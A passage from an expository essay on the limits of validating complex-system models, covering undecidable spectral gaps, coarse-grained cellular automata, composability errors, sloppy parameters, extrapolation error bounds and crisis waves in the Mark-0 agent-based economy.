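3. They therefore place many copies on a pattern of tiles that never repeats exactly but contains squares in sizes given by every power of 4. One edge of each square holds a computer with as much memory as fits. If the program halts, every square big enough to reach the halting step adds a little energy, and since the number of such squares grows with the lattice's area, the total grows without limit. If the program never halts, the total stays below zero, after a correction for the smallest squares.
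4. They combine all this with a gapless system and one extra state of zero energy. If the program halts, the computers' energy pushes everything else far above the extra state and leaves a gap of at least 1. If it does not halt, the continuum stays at the bottom.

The lattice is therefore gapped if and only if the program halts. Physicists usually study very large systems by simulating finite ones of increasing size and extrapolating, but Cubitt and colleagues point out that this method fails for their models. A lattice can look gapless at every size up to some threshold, at which a gap of 1 appears. The threshold can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. An engineer who has tested a circuit with up to twelve gates switching has a milder version of this problem, because testing thirteen is still possible. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial,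 and each site in them has a very large number of possible states.

### What infinite size contributes

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues explain that every undecidable problem involves an infinity, because an algorithm can settle any finite problem by trying all the possibilities. The infinity may be in the number of particles, the number of cases or the precision of the measurements. A numerical model has finitely many variables, stores them to finite precision and runs for a finite time, so its output is computable. The theorems therefore set no limit on what a modeller can learn from a run that finishes.

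Knowing that a property is computable may not help much in practice. A lattice of only 20 by 20 spins has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, arrangements, too many to try one by one. But the obstacle here is the amount of computation, which better methods or larger computers may reduce.

Gu and colleagues anticipate the objection that real systems are finite. They reply that physicists understand finite materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite ones. This gives physicists good reason to care about the theorem, but it matters less to someone validating a model, who compares a finite run with a finite set of measurements. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues add that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model and not to the material, so an experimenter who measures the property will always get a definite value. People who can measure the whole system therefore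 don't need the missing algorithm.

Later work has extended the results and exposed a weakness. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) list extensions to chains of particles, to phase diagrams and to systems with additional symmetry. They then show that an arbitrarily small change can destroy the result for chains. In the chain construction, boundary markers divide the chain into segments, each with its own computer. The energy a marker adds is cancelled exactly, apart from a tiny net reduction that makes segments energetically favorable. For a segment of length w this reduction is at most 1/2^(2^w), which for w = 5 is already less than one four-billionth. If each marker adds a fixed extra amount of energy, however small, that amount outweighs the reduction for all segments beyond a length that one can calculate. Longer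 computations then make no difference, and checking chains up to that length settles whether the system is gapped. Real materials always have small imperfections, which is a reason to doubt that undecidability in chains has much physical importance. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not know whether the square lattice has a similar weakness, since its tile pattern is much more rigid.

*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) is about a version of the gap that ignores the system's edges. An algorithm can produce upper bounds that approach the true gap, but no algorithm can produce lower bounds that do so, or calculate in general how quickly the upper bounds approach it. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studied whether a system's lowest-energy state also minimises every local interaction. For particles with a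 given number of possible states, checking systems up to some size is enough to decide this, but no algorithm can calculate the necessary size for every number of states. Modellers have a similar problem when they decide how many simulated people are enough to represent Chicago, because a sufficient number may exist without any rule for finding it.

The result closest to the idea of unknown unknowns is in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026), which examines whether a modeller can know in advance which variables will ever matter. The paper describes a system with infinitely many hidden bits and one visible bit, which the modeller wants to predict. At certain steps the system copies a hidden bit into the visible one, so the modeller needs to know that hidden bit. If the system copies the hidden bits in order, the modeller knows that every one will matter at some point.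 In another version, a computer runs all possible programs side by side, and the system copies hidden bit number n only when program number n halts. No algorithm can then determine, for every n, whether bit n will ever matter. If a bit does matter, the modeller will eventually find out, but may never be able to rule out the others.

Even here the modeller has a complete list of candidate variables, so each bit is a known unknown. Palessandro also proves that no list could cover every large-scale description of an infinite system, but notes that most of these descriptions have no apparent physical meaning. In principle, neither obstacle arises in a finite system with fully specified rules.

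### Predictable descriptions of irreducible rules

Sornette and colleagues gave little weight to proofs of unpredictability because scientists generally want only coarse-grained predictions. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether such predictions are possible for elementary automata.

They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a way of labelling each block, for example black if all its cells are 1 and white otherwise. Then they look for a rule that acts on the labels alone. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and labelling the result must give exactly the same answer as labelling the starting row and running the new rule for one step. If a labelling fails, they try another labelling or block size.

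Rule 146, for example, makes a cell 1 if the cell and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and it produces seemingly random patterns. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if it reads 111. Three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. After three steps, a block is therefore black exactly if it and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is rule 128, under which black areas shrink steadily from their edges.

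Under rule 146, changing one cell inside a white block can alter the pattern over an ever wider area, but the change never affects the labels as long as the block stays white. Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct an example that makes the reason obvious. Each cell has a letter that evolves by rule 110 and a digit that evolves by rule 128. The combined automaton is irreducible, but predicting the digits alone requires only rule 128.

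Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of complexity. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric counterparts, and suspected this was because they lacked computing power. These figures date from 2004 to 2006. Others have since worked on the search method, for example in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

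The count of 240 includes some very weak successes. Rule 110 can never generate the sequence 01010, so if one labels that sequence black and all others white, every block is white after one step. This prediction is always correct but almost useless. *Prediction* presents this as rule 110 becoming "relatively simple and predictable", and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description, but the evidence is weaker than these accounts suggest. Rule 146 has a useful coarse version, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had no proof that the rule itself is irreducible. A universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik is a better example. With a suitable choice for the parts of its rule that they left open, it has a coarse version that correctly tracks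 three kinds of lasting structure. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue, from numerical evidence, that almost all automata have a coarse version at a large enough scale.

They could accept any labelling that worked, whereas a modeller needs one that includes the quantity of interest. If such a labelling exists, as it does for the pressure of a gas, irreducible detail need not prevent the modeller from predicting and checking that quantity, even though coarse-graining discards information about the model's parameters. But rule 128 cannot be used to find the state of a particular cell of rule 146 inside a white area.

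### Valid parts and an invalid whole

Good component models can make a bad model of the whole, even when there are only two components. Suppose part A of a machine outputs 10.1 and its model gives 9.9, an error of about 2 per cent. This output feeds part B, a switch that trips if its input is above 10, and the model of B is exact. The modeller accepts errors of up to 5 per cent, so both models pass. The real switch receives 10.1 and trips, but in the combined model it receives 9.9 and does not trip.

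A component model can also fail its test while the combined model gets the outcome right. If the model of A gave 12, its error would be about 19 per cent and it would fail, but the combined model would correctly predict that the switch trips. So passing the component tests is neither sufficient nor necessary for predicting the outcome correctly.

The mistake is in the tolerance, because connecting part A to the switch changed what A's model is used for. An error of 5 per cent may be acceptable to someone who wants to know A's output, but the switch depends only on whether that output is above 10. If the true output is 10.1, the model has to be accurate to within 1 per cent, whereas if it is 15, an error of 30 per cent would not affect the switch.

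A modeller who knows about the threshold can pass on a range instead of a single number. If the model of A is within 5 per cent of the truth, a result of 9.9 means the true output is between about 9.4 and 10.4, and the combined model should report that the switch may or may not trip. If the result is below 9.5 or above 10.5, an error of that size cannot change the prediction. However, the people who test part A may not know that anyone will connect it to a switch, which is one reason tests at the base of a validation hierarchy can mislead.

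Simulation researchers study this problem as "composability". *Models, Composability, and Validity* (Weisel, 2004) distinguishes syntactic composability, which means that components can be connected, from semantic composability, which means that the combination is meaningful. In an example from the National Academies, two models might connect without making sense together because one supplies "the temperature", meaning an average along a path into the ocean, and the other needs the air temperature on a battlefield. The combined model in the switch example is wrong even though there is no such mismatch in meaning between its components.

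Weisel and Petty have worked on the subject together, for instance in *Model Composition and Reuse* (2019), and other modellers credit Petty with a general proof. In a mailing-list exchange, *Credibility "for EACH USE"*, Morse (2021) refers to the "provable impossibility" of asserting that a composition is valid. The switch example is enough to prove this if it means that valid parts do not guarantee a valid whole, since one counterexample refutes a guarantee. But the phrase is too strong if it means that nobody can ever say anything about the combination.

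One more assumption lets us limit the error. Suppose that any change in the input of part B changes its output by at most K times as much. If the model of A is wrong by at most a, and the model of B by at most b, then the combined model is wrong by at most Ka + b. With K = 2, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the error cannot exceed 0.5. A switch has no such K, because the slightest change near 10 can flip it. Even without a switch, the limit may be too loose to be useful in a long chain. If ten parts in a row each double the error they receive, an error of 0.2 grows to more than 200.

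Waites (2021), replying in the same exchange, described another favourable case, in which two processes change the same quantity and their rates add up. The modeller can then alternate between the two models in short time steps, and the error from combining them shrinks as the steps get shorter. Suppose an empty tank gains 1 litre a minute and leaks at a rate, in litres a minute, equal to the number of litres it contains. After 0.1 minutes it holds 0.0952 litres. Running the leak and then the inflow in a single step gives 0.1, which is about 0.005 too much, while ten steps of 0.01 minutes reduce the error to about 0.0005. But shorter steps cannot correct a wrong model of the leak, and they do not help if the inflow depends on the leak in a way that neither model includes, because the rates then no longer add up.

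In *Theorems in Service of Sound Composition, Rapid Modeling and Scalable Analysis*, Bender, Sullivan and Kelm at Sandia aim to guarantee that a module's assurance case, the documented argument that the module is sound, still holds inside a larger system. To do this, they let modules share data only in patterns that a program can check automatically. This helps with verification, but the model of the switch would pass any such check. It meets its specification with an input of 9.9, and only a comparison with the real part A can show that the input should have been 10.1.

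## Why a model can match collective behaviour and still be wrong

A model with the wrong rules for its parts can still reproduce the behaviour of the whole. This error is harder to notice than the opposite one, in which the model of each part of a machine passes its tests but the model of the whole machine fails. Large-scale behaviour often depends on only a few combinations of a system's details, so two models with the same values for those combinations give almost the same large-scale results, however much they differ otherwise. People can therefore predict a great deal without knowing the details, but they learn little from a good match about whether the details are right.

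### Two rules with the same spread

Imagine many particles that start at site 0 on a long row of numbered sites and move at random, independently of one another. Under rule A, a particle moves one site left or one site right at each step, with probability 1/2 each. Under rule B, it jumps three sites left or three sites right at each step, with probability 1/18 each, and otherwise stays where it is.

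Neither rule favours a direction, so the average position stays at 0. The average squared distance moved in one step, which is the variance, is 1² × 1 = 1 under rule A and 3² × 2/18 = 1 under rule B. The variances of independent steps add up, so after 100 steps the variance is 100 under both rules and the particles have spread by its square root, 10 sites. Suppose an experimenter cannot see single sites and only counts particles in bins of six. These are the percentages to expect in the middle bins after 100 steps:

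| Sites | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| −12 to −7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| −6 to −1 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| 0 to 5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| 6 to 11 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| 12 to 17 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The experimenter would have to count several thousand particles to tell the rules apart. If the real particles follow rule B and a modeller assumes rule A, the model will probably pass this test and will also predict the bins well after 200 or 1,000 steps.

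If a barrier blocks site 10, a particle that tries to move there stays put. Without the barrier, about one particle in seven is beyond site 10 after 100 steps under either rule. With it, none gets past under rule A, because particles move one site at a time. Under rule B, particles visit only multiples of three, so they still jump from 9 to 12 and about one in seven gets past. (A barrier at site 9 would stop particles under both rules.) A modeller who recommended the barrier at site 10 because the model fitted well would be wrong about its effect.

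Observations that recorded each particle's exact site, instead of only its bin, would have exposed the mistake. After 100 steps, rule A leaves particles only on even-numbered sites, so a single particle at site 3 would rule it out.

### What large-scale data can reveal

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, calculated how much information about a model's parameters survives when people observe only collective behaviour. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. If the model has parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and gives each possible observation x a probability P(x), the entry in row μ and column ν of the matrix is

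g_μν = − Σₓ P(x) · ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν

where the sum runs over all possible observations. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, explain that the matrix gives the distance between two nearby sets of parameter values in units of standard deviations. Two sets are far apart if data can easily distinguish them.

Suppose an instrument measures only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, with a random error of 1. All four entries of the matrix are then 1. Its eigenvalues, which measure how sensitive the predictions are to separate combinations of parameters, are 2 for the sum and 0 for the difference. The data can therefore be used to estimate the sum but not the difference, because an equal decrease in θ₂ offsets any increase in θ₁. Researchers call a combination with a large eigenvalue "stiff" and one with a small eigenvalue "sloppy". The amount of data needed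 to measure a combination to a given precision is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

Machta and colleagues first studied particles on a row of sites, as in the example above. At each step a particle can stay put or hop up to three sites in either direction, and each of these seven possibilities has its own parameter. Rules A and B are special cases of this model. The seven parameters need not add up to 1, so the model can create or lose particles. All the particles start at site 0. An experimenter later measures how many are at each site, with the same measurement error at every site.

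After one step, the number of particles at each site depends on only one parameter; the number at site 2, for example, depends only on the parameter for hopping two sites to the right. The experimenter can therefore measure all seven parameters equally well, and all seven eigenvalues are 1. After several steps, particles can reach the same site by many sequences of hops, so each count depends on several parameters. Machta and colleagues show that, if there is no average drift, the eigenvalues after a large number of steps t are proportional to t^(3/2 − n), with n from 0 to 6.

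The largest eigenvalue (n = 0) corresponds to the rate at which the system creates particles, the second to their average drift, and the third to the diffusion constant, which determines how fast they spread. The other four correspond to finer features of the distribution, such as its lopsidedness and the thickness of its tails. If the experimenter waits 100 times longer, measuring the creation rate takes a thousandth as much data and measuring the drift takes a tenth as much. The diffusion constant takes ten times as much, the fourth combination a thousand times as much, and the seventh a billion times as much.

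The standard equation for diffusion has three terms, for creation, drift and spreading. It never needs a fourth, because random motion always causes some spreading, and the finer features are always harder to see than the spreading. Physicists can use the equation for particles in water without knowing the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and nobody could work out that angle from a diffusion experiment. Rules A and B both have no creation, no drift and the same diffusion constant. They differ in finer features, such as the average fourth power of a step, which is 1 under rule A and 9 under rule B.

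In the hopping model, random fluctuations average out on a large scale. To see what happens when they don't, Machta and colleagues studied the Ising lattice, the grid of spins that Gu and colleagues used in their undecidability proof. They gave it 13 parameters, one for a magnetic field and 12 for the interactions between a spin and its near neighbours. They simulated a 64 by 64 grid at its critical point, the temperature at which the material is about to become magnetic and contains patches of aligned spins of every size. Then they coarse-grained the observations by keeping only half of the spins, like the black squares of a chessboard, then half of those, and so on.

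With each halving, most of the eigenvalues shrank, but those for the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature hardly changed. These two combinations control the large patches, which remain visible when most of the spins are missing. So the large-scale behaviour has a simple description here too, even though the fluctuations never average out.

### Ten billion times more data

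Machta and colleagues compare these two models with models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a chain of chemical signals in a cell. In all five, the eigenvalues are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each combination is harder to measure than the one before by roughly the same factor. The smallest eigenvalues on their chart are about 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest, though that is where they cut off the chart and not a natural limit. If 100 observations are enough to measure the stiffest combination to some accuracy, measuring the sloppiest one shown to the same accuracy would take about a trillion.

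Since accuracy improves with the square root of the amount of data, the same combination has about 100,000 times less influence on the observed behaviour than the stiffest one. Someone who wants to predict only that behaviour can therefore ignore this combination. But *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) adds the condition that the predictions must depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. The counts in bins after 1,000 steps meet this condition, but the number of particles that get past a barrier does not, because it depends on the length of a single hop.

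The same insensitivity makes large-scale tests poor at finding small-scale mistakes. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes this problem for agent-based models. The rules in these models specify how individuals behave, but the available data are often about large groups, and many different rules produce the same group behaviour.

Sloppiness is common but not universal. Transtrum and colleagues report it in 17 models of biological systems, and *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) finds it in a standard ecological model of interacting species. But *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) describes a model whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of only about 100, so the data determine every combination of parameters.

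The eigenvalues also depend on how the modeller defines the parameters. For example, expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them. Transtrum and colleagues therefore also measure how far the predictions can move when the parameters take extreme values. This measure does not depend on the choice of units, and they find a similar hierarchy with it. Quinn and colleagues report proofs that some smooth models must have such a hierarchy.

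Sloppiness also depends on what the experimenter observes, which matters even more for validation. The hopping model is not sloppy with every step observed, nor is the Ising lattice with every spin observed, and Machta and colleagues expect no hierarchy in experiments that measure one parameter at a time. A modeller who doubts a model's rules can therefore test them with small-scale measurements, if such measurements are possible.

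### Evidence from living cells

*Bayesian comparison of Langevin dynamics for cell motility from positional observation* (Kato, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart of the two rules. It compares four models of how crawling amoebae move, using 261 tracks that record each cell's position every five seconds. In the simplest model, the cell moves purely at random. In the others, it tends to keep its velocity, has a preferred speed, or is influenced by its velocity further back in time.

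With all the positions, the model with a memory of past velocities came out best for all 261 tracks. With one position every 80 seconds, the model with a preferred speed came out best for 200 of them, and with one every 640 seconds, purely random movement did for most. The cells and their movements were the same each time. Part of the change must come from having less data, since the shortest tracks had only three positions left at the longest interval. Kato and colleagues also warn that measurement noise may have affected the result at five seconds. But when they simulated tracks with a memory model, so that they knew the right answer, the memory model also became hard to distinguish from random movement as the interval grew.

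Models of cell division have a similar problem. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with 13 free parameters and one with three. Both produce much the same oscillations. In the larger model, changes in the internal reaction rates can compensate for changes in how fast the cell makes and breaks down a key protein, so many combinations of rates give a cycle of about 40 minutes. The smaller model replaces those internal reactions with a response measured directly in experiments, which leaves less room for compensation. Gelens and colleagues conclude that sloppiness, where many parameter combinations produce nearly the same behaviour, helps prediction but makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model's mechanism. They don't think small models are always easier to constrain, since more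 measurements could also constrain the large one.

A natural remedy is to choose experiments that reveal the sloppy combinations of parameters. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, examined what happens if the model is also missing something. They began with a well-known model of how cells respond to growth factors. Its makers had fitted its 48 unknown parameters to 63 data points. The data left the parameters uncertain by factors between 50 and a million, yet the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Other researchers had since picked five experiments, out of more than 160,000 candidates, that together should determine every parameter to within 10 per cent.

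White and colleagues simulated these experiments, rather than performing them on cells, using a more detailed model with 70 parameters. It included some intermediate steps that the smaller model left out. They chose its parameters so that leaving out these steps would cause an error of no more than 10 per cent in any single reaction. Then they fitted the smaller model to the 7,000 simulated data points. If random noise had been the only source of error, the sum of the squared errors, measured in units of the noise, would have been about 7,000, but it was never below 96,000. The fit seemed to determine the parameters to within about 40 per cent, compared with a factor of a million before, but the model had lost all its power to predict.

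The omitted steps hardly affected the original experiments but mattered much more in the new ones. As with the switch that trips at 10, an error that was small in each part was too large for the whole. The result is encouraging for validation because a search for better parameter values exposed a structural mistake that the earlier successes had hidden. But a modeller who ran only the original experiments would have had no reason to suspect it.

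White and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with real data on how intestinal cells survive radiation. With 19 experiments, they estimated the model's systematic error at 0.76 times the experimental noise. After they added experiments chosen to constrain the parameters, bringing the total to 35, the estimate rose to 2.0 times the noise.

### Errors outside the tested range

Transtrum and colleagues compare a sloppy model to interpolation, which fills in values between known data points. The model can do this well even with the wrong parameters, as long as the real behaviour is smooth. Beyond the last data point, the wrong parameters can make its predictions inaccurate. Cooper, Bramson and Ames (2014), in *Intrinsic Uncertainties in Modeling Complex Systems*, asked how large these errors can become.

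Suppose that a model gives f(x), while the real system follows f(x) + c·e^(kx), where the second term is an effect that the modellers left out. They test the model from x = a to x = b and cannot detect errors smaller than ε. With c and k positive, the omitted term grows with x, so within the tested range it is largest at b. It just escapes detection if c·e^(kb) = ε, or c = ε·e^(−kb). At any x beyond b, the error is then ε·e^(k(x−b)), and adding it up from b to d gives

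∫ c·e^(kx) dx = (ε/k)·(e^(k(d−b)) − 1)

Let ε be 0.01 and let the tested range run from 0 to 1. For k = 1, the total error between 1 and 2 is only about 0.017. For k = 10, it is about 22, even though the total over the whole tested range is only about 0.001. Since k can be arbitrarily large, so can the error. More precise tests don't change this. If the modellers could detect errors 100 times smaller, a term with k of about 15 would still go undetected and cause the same error of about 22.

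The result proves that a harmful omission is possible, but not that it is likely, and it applies equally to simple and complex systems. The possibility is worth taking seriously in systems with emergent behaviour because feedback can make a small effect grow exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic. A threshold can cause an even more abrupt change, as in the circuit with a shared power supply.

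To set an upper limit on the error, modellers need knowledge from outside the tests. Cooper and colleagues suggest the conservation of energy as one source. Whatever the modellers have left out, the ball dropped from 100 metres cannot land faster than √(2gh), or about 44 metres per second, unless something gives it extra energy. A model that predicts a landing speed between 0 and 44 metres per second therefore cannot be wrong by more than 44. This limit is very loose, but the same reasoning holds at heights from which nobody has dropped a ball.

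Cooper and colleagues also suggest restricting the kinds of function that the omitted term can be. A classical result by Pafnuty Chebyshev shows how much this helps. If the term is a straight line that stays within 0.01 of zero from 0 to 1, its total between 1 and 2 cannot exceed 0.02. If it is a polynomial of degree four, the limit is about 1.6, or 80 times as much. So the limit depends heavily on the form we assume for a term that nobody has observed. Physicists can often justify such an assumption from established laws, but Cooper and colleagues point out that ecologists often cannot reduce a system to interactions that they understand well.

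In practice, they recommend adding a hypothetical term of plausible size to a model and checking how much the results change. Sornette and colleagues similarly suggest adding random new dimensions. If plausible additions make little difference, further work on the model is unlikely to improve it much. The method does not cover events whose effects nobody can estimate. The calculation above covers only effects that add to the model's output, and the error from omitting a factor that multiplies the output would also depend on the model.

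### Whether more detail reduces the uncertainty

Modellers who fear they have left something out often add detail to the model. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* that this usually widens the range of its predictions. They focus on models for which no validation data exist, such as those that forecast how a new epidemic will spread or how much radioactive material will leak from a waste store.

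Adding detail to a model can make its result more uncertain. Suppose a model multiplies independent factors, each uncertain by 20 per cent (meaning that its standard deviation is 20 per cent of its average). The result is uncertain by 20 per cent with one factor, 41 per cent with four and 69 per cent with ten. Detail can also reduce uncertainty. If a modeller replaces one factor that is uncertain by 50 per cent with two well-measured ones that are each uncertain by 10 per cent, the uncertainty falls to 14 per cent.

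Puy and colleagues describe a model by its "effective dimensions". One is the number of influential parameters, those that account for more than 5 per cent of the variance in the output, alone or through interactions with others. The other is the largest number of parameters that one must consider jointly to explain 99 per cent of the variance. In a test on more than two million artificial models, uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters and the order of their interactions, though not always. Some models with different effective dimensions were equally uncertain.

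One of Puy and colleagues' real examples follows radioactive material from a waste store into a surrounding buffer, then through rock, and finally to people who drink contaminated water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to two, five and six across these four stages. The uncertainty also grows at each stage, most of all between the buffer and the rock. They therefore propose that regulators limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer instead of the dose that people receive. Such a limit would be easier to defend with the model, but the dose is what harms people, so somebody would still have to decide how much leakage is safe.

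The width of a range of predictions doesn't show how large the error is, as another of their examples illustrates. To estimate how much water a crop needs, modellers can choose among about 50 equations for evaporation from a reference crop, and the results of two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. A modeller who picks one of these two gets a much narrower range of predictions than one who lets the computer choose between them at random. The narrower range is misleading because it leaves out the known uncertainty about which equation to use.

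Puy and colleagues accept that extra detail can reveal unexpected behaviour, and think the right amount depends on the model's purpose. The most detailed of the three epidemic models they compared gave the least certain predictions, but it was the only one that represented different vaccination strategies. Their results also do not contradict Quinn and colleagues' view that modellers can often add parameters without harming predictions. Quinn and colleagues consider models fitted to data, in which most new parameters turn out to be sloppy, while Puy and colleagues study models that no data constrain and count only the parameters that affect the output.

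Neither result is a reason to leave out an interaction that matters. If an engineer adds a variable supply voltage to the circuit model, its predictions become less certain but better, because the model no longer rules out errors that really occur.

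## Simulations in which every rule is known

People who build an agent-based model of an imaginary economy write every rule themselves, and nothing outside the program can affect the result. Even so, the program's behavior sometimes surprises them. They can't attribute the surprise to ignorance of a real system, as they could if a model of one failed because it omitted an interaction. These models therefore isolate one source of surprise, the difficulty of working out what known rules imply.

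### In what sense the behaviour is unknown

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who works on financial markets, calls this difficulty "radical complexity". In *Radical Complexity* (2021), he claims that a model can contain unknown unknowns even for people who know all its rules.

People can know a model's rules without knowing all their consequences. Every chess player knows the rules of chess, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Similarly, a model's makers may not think of some behaviour until a run produces it. This route to an unknown unknown is the easier of the two to deal with, because more runs can reveal the behaviour.

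Bouchaud also claims that the probability of a rare event can depend exponentially on a model's parameters, so that nobody can know it in practice. Suppose the yearly probability of a crash is e^(−a), and the data only narrow a to between 18 and 22. The probability could then be anything from one in 3.6 billion to one in 66 million. This is a known unknown, because the modellers have thought of the crash but don't know its probability. More runs of the model would not help, because they give the probability for one value of a without showing which value is right.

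Bouchaud concludes that economists should stop using such models for precise forecasts and use them instead as "scenario generators", which help people imagine what could happen. This use is reasonable, but it makes validation harder in one respect. A single year's data can show that a forecast of 5 per cent unemployment was wrong, but can't refute the claim that a crisis is possible, so testing a scenario requires checking the mechanism behind it.

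### The Mark-0 economy

Bouchaud's main example is Mark-0, which Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, created by simplifying an earlier model by the economist Domenico Delli Gatti and collaborators. Mark-0 contains thousands of firms, which the program treats individually, and households, which it treats as a single pool of savings. There is no foreign trade or technical progress, and no shock ever arrives from outside. Each worker makes one unit of a perishable good per time step. The main rules are:

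1. Households set aside a fixed share of their savings and wages, usually half, to spend. They divide it among the firms, and cheaper firms can get more of it.
2. Each firm compares its output with the demand for its goods, and hires or fires to close part of the gap. For example, a firm with 100 workers and orders for 110 units might hire two people, a fifth of the gap. With orders for 90 units, it might fire one person, a tenth of the gap. The ratio of these two fractions, here 2, is called R.
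3. A firm that could have sold more raises its price by a small random amount if the price is below average. A firm with unsold goods lowers its price if it is above average.
4. A firm that cannot pay its wages from its own cash borrows the difference.
5. A firm fails when its debt reaches Θ times its wage bill. A healthy firm may rescue it and pay off the debt. Otherwise it closes, households lose the amount of the debt from their savings, and a new firm replaces it after a random delay.

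Mark-0 has nine parameters besides the number of firms. Gualdi and colleagues found that most of them change the numbers but not the kind of outcome, which depends mainly on R and the debt limit Θ. They distinguish four kinds of outcome and call them phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam:

| Hiring speed relative to firing (R) | Debt limit (Θ) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below a critical value | Any | Almost everyone is unemployed |
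| Above it | Low | Some unemployment persists, up to about 50 per cent near the critical value |
| Above it | Medium | Almost everyone has a job, except during recurring crises |
| Above it | High | Almost everyone has a job |

The critical value of R is 1 or slightly less, depending on the other parameters. If firms can borrow without limit, unemployment jumps from nearly zero to 100 per cent as R falls below this value. The jump is perhaps easy to explain, since firms that fire faster than they hire will tend to shed workers.

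The crises were harder to anticipate. Unemployment stays close to zero for long periods, then suddenly shoots up and recovers, at almost regular intervals. No rule specifies a cycle, and one might expect the differences between firms, their random price changes and the random arrival of new firms to blur any rhythm. Gualdi, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) recall in *Endogenous crisis waves* that they "first disbelieved" their results.

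### Why the firms fail together

In this part of the map, firms tend to employ too many people and lose money, so they drift towards the debt limit. When a firm closes, households lose savings and spend less, and the other firms lose money faster.

An example with three firms shows how this can synchronise their failures. Suppose that, left alone, they would fail in months 2, 5 and 8, and that each failure brings the survivors three months closer to their own. When the first firm fails in month 2, the second has three months left and loses all three, so it fails too. The third had six months left and loses three for each failure, so it also fails in month 2. If all three restart with the same amount of cash, they will reach the limit together again. If each failure brought the survivors only one month closer, the firms would fail in months 2, 4 and 6, and there would be no crisis.

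Mark-0 is too complicated to solve exactly, so the 2014 paper reduces each firm to a single number, its distance from bankruptcy. This distance changes at random but tends to shrink, at an average speed of

v(t) = v₀ + β·Θ·F(t)

where v₀ is the speed without any failures, F(t) is the fraction of firms that fail per unit of time, and β measures how much each failure hurts the others. The equations always have a steady state, in which new firms replace failed ones at a constant rate. To find out whether it lasts, Gualdi and colleagues calculated what happens after a small disturbance. The disturbance changes over time as e^(αt), where α is a complex number. If its real part is negative, the disturbance dies away. If the real part is positive and the imaginary part is not zero, the disturbance oscillates and grows into waves of bankruptcies.

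For one choice of the other parameters, the calculation predicts that waves begin when the replacement rate exceeds about 35.15 in the model's units. Waves also began at that value when the equations were solved numerically, and a simulation of 100,000 firms gave identical results. The waves still occur when new firms start with moderately different amounts of cash, and when a firm that exceeds the debt limit fails only with some probability per unit of time.

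By Bedau's strict standard, the waves in the reduced model are not even weakly emergent, because they can be derived without a simulation. How surprising they are also depends on what a person already knows. Gualdi and colleagues point out that mathematicians had understood since the late 1960s that interacting oscillators can synchronise, as fireflies do when thousands flash in unison. Someone who knew that theory well might have guessed that the firms would do the same. The knowledge is reusable, since *Good speciation and endogenous business cycles in a constraint satisfaction macroeconomic model* (2020) traces periodic crises in a different model economy to the same mechanism.

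These results do not establish that real recessions arise in this way, and Gualdi and colleagues insist in the 2013 paper that their claims are about the models and not necessarily about economic reality. The crises also depend on the rules chosen. At the settings they tested, the crisis phase vanished when healthy firms rescued about a fifth or more of the failing ones, which spared households the cost of those bankruptcies. Evidence on who bears the cost of real bankruptcies would therefore be more relevant to this scenario than another run of the model.

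### An interest-rate policy that backfires

*Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2015) adds interest rates and a central bank to Mark-0. When rates rise relative to inflation, households spend less, and indebted firms fire faster and hire more slowly. The central bank raises its rate when inflation or employment is above target and lowers it when they are below. A single number can set the strength of both responses. At a strength of 0.5, inflation that is 0.1 percentage points per time step above target adds 0.5 points to the interest rate, and at a strength of 1 it adds a full point.

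They started from an economy in which unemployment would be about 33 per cent without intervention, and gave the bank a target of 5 per cent. With a policy strength of 0.5, the bank brought unemployment down to about 7 per cent and kept inflation on target. With a strength of 1, unemployment and inflation swung violently, in cycles of about four years if one time step stands for a month. Someone who had tested only the moderate policy would have had good reason to recommend it, but might also have assumed that a stronger one would bring unemployment closer to the target.

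The danger depends on how near the economy is to a boundary between phases. The debt limit in this experiment was 2. With a limit of 3, which is further from the boundary, the economy remained stable up to a strength of about 1.3.

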